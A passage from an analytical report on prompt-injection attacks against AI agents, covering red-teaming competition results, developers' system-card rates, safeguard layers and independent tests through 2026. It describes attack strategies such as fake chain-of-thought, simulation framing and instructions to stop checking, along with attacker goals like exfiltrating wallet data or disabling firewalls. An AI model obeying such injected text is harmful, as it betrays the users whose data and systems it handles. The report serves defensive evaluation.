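Requiring concealment lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the final rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply passed the second check in 23.7% of such cases, so its final rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The 2% rate is more relevant to someone whose agent has just sent a confidential file to a stranger, since being told about it helps little.

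### How 0.5% of attempts broke 13 scenarios

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 per scenario. About 60 attempts (0.5%) succeeded, across 13 of the 37 scenarios (35.1%).

If the chance had been 0.5% in every scenario, the formula for repeated attempts gives

1 − (1 − 0.005)³²⁴ ≈ 80%

That would be about 30 broken scenarios, more than twice the actual number. The successes were therefore concentrated in 13 scenarios, which averaged four or five each, and the other 24 had none. If every scenario received the same number of attempts, the success rate in those 13 was about 1.4%.

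An unbroken scenario may still be breakable. If each attempt had a 0.9% chance of working, 324 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. People also give up on scenarios that look hopeless, and some of the 24 may have received far fewer than 324 attempts.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on Gray Swan's website, concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. But participants could add to the total by reusing a working trick, without finding a new weakness, so the steady rise doesn't mean that attackers would eventually have broken all 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5.

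The post also warns that 0.5% is serious because an agent may read thousands of outside items a day. But most emails and web pages contain no attack, let alone one by someone who knows the agent's task. The post ends by advertising Gray Swan's security products, so the company has a commercial interest in readers finding the figure alarming.

### Tools, screens and code

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. With so many attempts, chance can't explain the gaps, but differences in the attackers' goals and in the models tested could. The screen scenarios left out three open-weight models that can't read images, and open-weight models were generally easier to attack.

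Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding agents at work, whereas a language model made up some of the tool results in the other scenarios. The researchers suggest that the realistic coding material was more similar to the models' safety training data. If so, the higher attack success rate for tools may be partly due to less realistic scenarios.

The average also hides large differences between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen, compared with 8.9% when it used tools. Opus 4.5 was also weakest when operating a screen, at 1.1% compared with 0.6% for tools. A company that wants an agent to use a browser would learn little from either model's overall rate.

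### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine from each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (repeat on the same model) | 44% to 81% |
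| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | 12% to 69%, including Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that gets past a well-defended model is likely to work on weaker ones, but one developed on a weak model may exploit a fault that stronger models don't share. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do best to practise on the strongest, though this takes more attempts. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

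Only 44 of the replayed attacks were ones that had broken Opus 4.5, so the 44% to 81% range is less precise than a reader might expect from the size of the whole collection. Participants could also try an attack on several models during the competition and adapt one that worked. Some of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may already have been tried or adapted this way, which would make them transfer unusually well to other models.

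About 67 of the replayed attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those had broken it before, so at most about 45 of the roughly 2,600 attacks developed against other models succeeded, or about 1.7%. A developer who replayed only other models' attacks would have found the result very reassuring, even though participants had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios.

Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in the earlier competition, and had also found that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. For example, an attack that broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet often worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet too. According to CAISI's account of the Arena, attacks that work across many models may exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

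### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation (−0.31) could be due to chance. With 13 models, it would have to be about 0.55 in either direction to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

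Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability for resisting attacks. Results from the 2025 competition also showed little connection between ability and attack success. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates.

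The "security by incompetence" from the WASP tests offered little protection in the Arena. The harmful action was usually one step closely related to the user's task, so almost any of the models could carry it out, and the attack's success depended on whether the model accepted the instruction.

### Kinds of attack

Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in the attempts, which used about four each on average. The most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as if it had already decided to act, and this worked in 4.3% of attempts. Others included telling the model to stop checking for danger, promising rewards or threatening punishment, and imitating the markers that separate one speaker's words from another's. Appeals to emotion were the least successful, at 1.6%.

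Most attack strategies had success rates between 3% and 4.3%, while the rates for the best and worst models differed seventeenfold, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of strategy. Small differences between strategies are hard to interpret because the strategies overlapped and skilled participants may have preferred some of them.

With only minor changes, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the agent's situation as a simulation that the attacker's text controlled. All 63 versions of the template in the replayed collection came from one participant. The organisers had removed exact duplicates from the competition data, but a copy with one changed word still counted as a separate attack.

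Counting near-copies can mislead developers who train models on successful attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two attack programs and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak.

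The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective new attack hijacked it in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. Three of the four set-ups in the study showed the same pattern. The researchers think both programs kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection added more rewordings than new tricks.

They then rewarded an attack program for finding new techniques and trained models on the results. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against those models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The models were small, but there was still a wide gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks against a defence published in late 2026.

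### How far to trust the Arena's rates

Some features of the Arena made attacks easier than they would be in practice. The organisers showed participants the conversation and the target action, and asked developers to turn off any classifiers or filters that normally protect their models. The attack success rates are therefore for the models themselves, not for finished products.

Other features made attacks harder or excluded some. The agent had to hide what it had done, and attackers had only a single turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. The organisers' upper bound therefore covers only hidden, single-turn attacks.

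Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, which many users would switch on. Its effect on attack success is uncertain. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without extended reasoning and 30% with it. In the 2025 competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant to attacks and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three models that used extended reasoning in the Arena, and it still had the highest attack success rate.

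The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, and people could choose which models and scenarios to attack. However, the organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and this number was not clearly related to the success rate. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. GPT-5.1 is a partial exception, because it was added only for the second main round.

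Several developers were involved in testing their own models. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the authors, but none are from Google, whose model did worst. The developers' involvement is a reason for caution, but it didn't guarantee a good result. Amazon helped design the scenarios, and 51% of the replayed attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier. Gray Swan released its testing software to the public and gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISI, which can check the results independently.

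Developers have since reported later models' scores on benchmarks drawn from the Arena, but these benchmarks replay the same collection of attacks, so they are again fixed tests. Gray Swan planned to keep the attacks current by running new competitions. One opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

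Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models had become much more robust since the company's first contest in 2024, and that fewer people now had both the skill and the willingness to attack them. So lower rates in a new contest could partly reflect a shortage of strong attackers. Fredrikson also said that models on the public platform now have guardrails. If these include the filters that the earlier organisers turned off, the new rates will not be directly comparable with the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%.

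## 2025 and 2026: the rates developers report for their own agents

The Arena's organisers asked developers to turn off the filters around their models, but developers' own tests can show how much such safeguards help. In a browser test that Anthropic published in July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with them. For its successor, Claude Opus 5, the rates were 3.70% and zero. OpenAI uses different tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an automated test that OpenAI designed.

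### Claude for Chrome in 2025

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic first released as a research preview, is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it compared the preview's safeguards with an improved set. An internal attack program made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining injection techniques known to work.

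| Model | No safeguards | Preview's safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The preview's safeguards stopped about 20% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the two Sonnet models, and only 5% of those against Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards stopped at least 80% of such attacks on every model. Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 with the old ones, so updating the safeguards mattered more than updating the model.

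The new safeguards included better classifiers and a better way of steering Claude after a classifier finds something. The classifiers scan all outside content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Anthropic also trains Claude by putting injections into simulated web pages and rewarding it for refusing to follow them.

These rates are per attempt and count only attacks that the agent encountered. An attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in more than 1.4% of environments. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

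### The test of 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic's 2026 browser test has 129 scenarios. Each contains an attack by professional red teamers, which appears in a screenshot or in the text of a page. The testers chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, and kept them all out of the models' training. The agent runs in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, and faces ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in total. A script checks whether the attack worked.

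The July results cover four models. Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models. Mythos 5 belongs to Anthropic's most capable class and is available only to approved users. "Auto mode" is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | On | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
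| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | On | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | On | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Anthropic's reported browser attack success rate rose from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but the tests were different. The 2025 test used a program that recombined known tricks, while the 2026 test used attacks by professionals, so the increase doesn't mean the agents got worse. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives other rates for the 2026 test from the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview, the predecessor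 of Mythos 5.

The same article reports a 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning on and the safeguards of that time. By July the rate had fallen to 0.08%, a drop from about six successful attempts to one.

The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic took the attacks from tests on Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The 3.70% therefore measures how well attacks on an older model transfer to Opus 5, and red teamers who worked on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often. Opus 4.8 directly followed Opus 4.7 and may share more of its weaknesses. But the attacks' age alone can't explain the difference, since they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5.

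### How the two layers of safeguards work

Auto mode uses Anthropic's probes to screen the agent's inputs and its classifier to screen the agent's outputs for dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Suppose an attack persuades the model with probability m, escapes the probes with probability a and escapes the classifier with probability b. If these events are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

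m × a × b

For Opus 4.8, m is 31.5% and the final rate is 0.08%, so a × b is about 1 in 400. Two layers that each missed one attack in 20 would produce that result. Anthropic doesn't publish the two miss rates for the browser, so the real values of a and b may be quite different.

Anthropic designed the layers to fail independently, but some attacks could get past both. In the earlier example of the $45 mouse, the seller's text could read like ordinary sales copy, and the user did want the agent to add a mouse to the cart, so there would be little for either layer to flag. Both should be better at catching an instruction to email a password to a stranger.

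Anthropic also tested the probes without the classifier. With Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, the probes cut the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% with extended reasoning and from 17.44% to 4.11% without it. When the same model operated a desktop computer through screenshots, the corresponding reductions were from 7.14% to 5.11% and from 6.21% to 3.75%. The probes stopped at least 70% of otherwise successful attacks in coding, but no more than 40% in computer use.

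Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so people who use it without auto mode have one layer of protection. The July browser results cover only agents with both layers or none, so the risk to these users with Opus 5 presumably lies between zero and 3.70% per attempt.

The browser results also don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. Such false alarms can make an agent much less useful. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the detector that resisted attacks best also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half. Anthropic evidently considers this drawback acceptable in auto mode, since by September it had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent.

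### Why ten attempts broke fewer scenarios than expected

The browser test gives both per-attempt and per-scenario rates, so readers can use it to check the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a per-attempt rate p of 31.5% and k = 10 attempts, the formula predicts that attackers would break about 98% of scenarios on Opus 4.8, but they broke 63%.

| Model, extended reasoning on | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, observed |
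|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 126 (98%) | 81 (63%) |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 125 (97%) | 71 (55%) |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 41 (31%) | 11 (9%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 12 (9%) | 9 (7%) |

The prediction fails because, as in the Arena, some scenarios are far easier to break than others. About 48 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded on average.

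Repeating the same text therefore has limited value for an attacker. If each attempt had a 44% chance of succeeding in each of the 11 scenarios, three attempts would break about nine of them, and seven more would break only the other two. To break one of the other 118 scenarios, the attacker would probably need a different attack.

Sonnet 5 is the exception, because its 12 successful attacks were spread across nine scenarios, most of which broke only once in ten attempts. That is close to what chance would produce if every scenario were equally hard. More attempts might therefore have broken more scenarios, even though Sonnet 5's per-attempt rate was the lowest of the four.

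The error also grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, and 99% for a hundred, which is far above it.

### What zero out of 129 can establish

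A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the 129 scenarios were a random sample from all the situations a browser agent might face, and attackers could break a share q of those situations within ten attempts. The chance that a sample of 129 would contain no breakable scenario is (1 − q)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

With 95% confidence, the true share is below about 2.3%. Using all 1,290 attempts would make this bound ten times lower, but it would treat the ten attempts at each scenario as independent, and the clustering of successes shows that they aren't.

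By the same method, the one broken scenario for Opus 4.8 gives an upper bound of about 3.6%. The test therefore can't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode.

The result is also weaker evidence about auto mode than the number 129 suggests. The safeguards could make a difference only in scenarios where the attack would otherwise have succeeded, and Opus 5 with extended reasoning had about 11 of those. Safeguards that miss nearly a quarter of such attacks could still stop all 11. Mythos 5 provides a better test because about 71 attacks would have succeeded without auto mode, and auto mode stopped them all. By the same reasoning, its miss rate is probably below about 4%.

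All these bounds require a random sample, but Anthropic selected the scenarios, and the attacks were developed on an older model. The published description also doesn't indicate that the red teamers could revise their text after auto mode blocked it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-5 Mini, a fixed attack never worked, but a program that kept revising its text succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A bound from a fixed set of attacks can't rule out a similar increase in successful attacks on auto mode.

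Some press coverage went further than the evidence. In July 2026, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, though it noted that Anthropic's claim was about its own software and that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. For a company that builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without comparable safeguards, the 3.70% rate is the appropriate starting point.

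### Computer use

In the computer-use tests, the agent sees a desktop through screenshots and operates it with a mouse and keyboard. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reported an attack success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt with extended reasoning. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the test that Anthropic reported in July has 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards of the time protected only three more scenarios against a persistent attacker, and three others withstood 200 attempts even without safeguards. According to the formula, that would be practically impossible at a success rate of 17.8% per attempt.

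By July, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded in 7.14% of attempts and 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, and all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The formula would have spread them over about nine scenarios.

If the 14 scenarios were a random sample, one broken scenario would be compatible with a true share of breakable scenarios of up to 30%. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the test can't establish that attacks on Opus 5 rarely succeed across the much larger range of things people do on a computer.

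### Coding, and a safeguard that made agents easier to hijack

In coding, none of 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded. Five months later, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts and 23 of 40 scenarios with extended reasoning. Without it, they succeeded in 17.44% of attempts and 38 of 40 scenarios. The increase is more likely due to a stronger attacker than to a much weaker model. The later test used Shade, the Gray Swan program that had refined its attacks against earlier models on the same scenarios.

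The 0.56% that Anthropic reported in July for Opus 5 as a coding agent did not last long either. In September, Anthropic published new results for the same 40 scenarios:

| Model, extended reasoning on | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, probes on | Share of responses from Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 95% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 99% |
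| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 0% |

The last column explains most of the rise. Anthropic's newest models have a classifier that is meant to stop people from using them for hacking. When it detects a risky request, it can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Earlier tests ran without this fallback. In the September test, the classifier sent almost all of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

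A safeguard against harmful users had therefore made the agent more vulnerable to harmful content. Users who had chosen Fable 5.1 got the resistance of a model two generations older in the very tasks where someone was attacking them. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary coding, because Shade's scenarios set off the classifier unusually often. On a different benchmark, only about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs switched to the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

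The 369 direct answers were to the requests that the classifier labeled harmless. Those requests may have contained the milder attacks, so the answers don't prove that Fable 5.1 resists every attack.

Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic describes the resulting success rates as high in absolute terms and plans to use this version as its main coding test. Future cards may therefore show higher rates for coding agents even if they are no easier to attack than today's.

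### GPT-Red and OpenAI's results

OpenAI used to publish much less about hijacking. Its GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score near the maximum, and now tests with an attacker it trains itself.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model of the same name that learns to attack by playing against other models, the defenders. It receives a goal and control over one part of the environment, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file. It writes an attack, sees how the defender responds and tries again. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. The defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders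 improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI spent about as much compute training GPT-Red as it did on some of its largest post-training runs. It then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it.

OpenAI measured GPT-Red's strength by rebuilding the Arena's scenarios and having GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. As recently as November 2025, Anthropic had written that people consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks, and people had also beaten the search program in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made. If the human figure comes from the original competition, participants also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most other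 models, because it was added late.

An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The same strategy had been the most successful one in the Arena.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. The attack success rate thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or from about one attempt in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol, but the user is the attacker in those, so the figure does not measure hijacking.

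The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI trained and tested its models against the same kind of attacker. A model could learn to recognise GPT-Red's typical attacks without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. Results for the three GPT-5.6 models give some reason to suspect this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists their attack success rates on OpenAI's indirect tests as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The order is reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where human attackers succeed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

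Results can depend heavily on the situation. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior. Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, although it resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions.

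### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan's benchmark is the nearest thing to a common test. It grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and replays attacks that worked on several models. The main score is the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at a scenario, averaged over scenarios. Developers have published scores on three versions of the attack set:

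| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic, July) | 1,804 attacks (Anthropic, September) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI, September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – |
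| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

The larger sets are harder. Sol's attack success rate rose from 20.0% to 27.0% and Opus 5's from 2.0% to 4.8%. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% therefore overstates the gap between them. Using Opus 5's score on the larger set narrows its lead from 6.5 percentage points to 3.7.

Changing the sets was defensible because attacks tend to work best on the model they were developed on, which makes a model that took part in a competition look worse than one that didn't. Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's July score as not comparable for this reason. In September it left out the older models that participants had recently targeted, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

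Comparing the two larger sets is more reasonable, since both draw on competitions from the first half of 2026 and their sizes differ by only six attacks. On those sets, the attack success rate is 4.8% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. But the safeguards in the tests differed. OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but with the classifiers that can pass a request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes other companies' models ran as the public can use them, with whatever safeguards that includes. A single ranking would therefore mix models tested without prompt injection protections with products that may include them.

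The differences between the highest and lowest rates are large enough to be meaningful despite these problems. In Anthropic's July results, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. On the September set, most models from other companies had attack success rates between 24% and 53%, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

An average over different kinds of agent can still mislead a buyer. Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate combines 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. It is also based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs.

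### Capability and extended reasoning

As in the Arena, more capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks, and a model that did well on one test could do badly on another. The table shows Anthropic's July results with extended reasoning on and no safeguards. The first three columns give the attack success rate per attempt, and the last gives the success rate within 15 attempts.

| Model | Browser | Coding | Computer use | Gray Swan |
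|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 5.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the four models to attack in the browser and in coding, but did worst on Gray Swan's benchmark. Browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, the most capable model overall, about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it highlighted the model's score on Gray Swan's benchmark, which was the best up to then. That score was a poor guide to how well the bare model would resist attacks in the browser.

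Newer versions do not always improve on earlier ones. The browser attack success rate rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's July card does not explain the increase. Differences in training are the obvious possible cause, but the published results can't confirm this.

The effect of extended reasoning also depends on the task. With Opus 4.8, it lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, and made little difference in computer use. In the earlier tests, longer reasoning seemed to give attacks more chances to succeed, but the browser result could have a simpler cause. If the red teamers developed their attacks on Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning on, those attacks would probably work best on models in the same setting.

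The July comparison is unreliable for the newer models in coding and computer use. Gray Swan later found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had left reasoning optional for Claude 5 models. The corrected coding results for Opus 5 are 2.68% with extended reasoning and 3.61% without, but Opus 4.8 answered many of those requests. Anthropic ran the browser test itself, and the reasoning setting made almost no difference to Opus 5's results in that test.

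### The newest models

The latest of these rates date from September 2026. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision. As Mythos 5 showed, such gains don't guarantee better resistance to attacks.

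There are no known attack success rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 or Google's Gemini 4, though some may exist. The most recent scores for Google's models in this comparison come from a competitor's system card.

### Whether the tests favor the attacker

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents they test. They also choose the tests, which safeguards to switch on and what to publish. Both have retired tests on which their models scored near the maximum. Retiring them is sensible because they no longer distinguish one model from another, but it makes progress hard to follow from one system card to the next.

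Anthropic has nevertheless published much that is unflattering to it, including the 29.7% for Mythos 5, the side effect of its hacking classifier and the correction of Gray Swan's error. Outsiders can also use its per-scenario counts to check how attacks are distributed. OpenAI gives only an average for GPT-Red's attacks on Astra, so readers can't tell whether the 0.21% is spread over many scenarios or concentrated in a few where Astra almost always fails.

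Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger because they assume a "deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker can practise on the same scenarios the test uses and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and every failed attempt increases the risk that someone notices.

This point is fair for 200 attempts on one person's coding agent, but weaker for products anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy without alerting the victim. OpenAI demonstrated something similar with a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated version to practise on. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and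 offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

Attackers can also make many attempts while targeting each person only once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack succeeded 0.56% of the time on average, about six recipients' agents would follow the email's instructions, and the 994 failures might not prompt anyone to warn those six people in time.

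The tests favor the defender in one respect, because the browser red teamers and Shade's coding attacker both practised on earlier models. Anthropic's previous system cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model.

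## 2026: independent tests and attacks on released products

Independent researchers have also found low attack success rates, but only under some conditions. A University of Pennsylvania group tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks planted in emails, files and a public web post succeeded in 1 of 150 cases, but attacks sent through group chats succeeded in all 15. For the newest models, a security company reports rates between 2.4% and 15.2% in long office tasks. Other researchers have attacked publicly available AI browsers, and scammers have begun to plant text meant for agents on the open web.

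### One agent, seven channels

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent program that can run on various language models. The researchers installed it on a rented server with a browser, a working Gmail account, test accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a folder of simulated private files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. Because the Gmail account worked, they could check whether an email containing data had actually been sent to a stranger, whereas a simulated test only logs the attempt.

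The attacker had one of five goals: to find wallet details and email them to a stranger, turn off the firewall and automatic updates, run a script from the attacker's site, forward a summary of private mail, or send cryptocurrency. The researchers wrote ten kinds of text for each goal and placed each one in an email, a file on the server and a Gist (a public page for sharing text or code), making 150 cases. They also posted one text for each goal in each chat app, and added four cases in which the agent fetched code from the attacker's repository.

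A language model judged the transcripts, and the researchers inspected sent mail, transaction records and security settings wherever an attack would have left a trace. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
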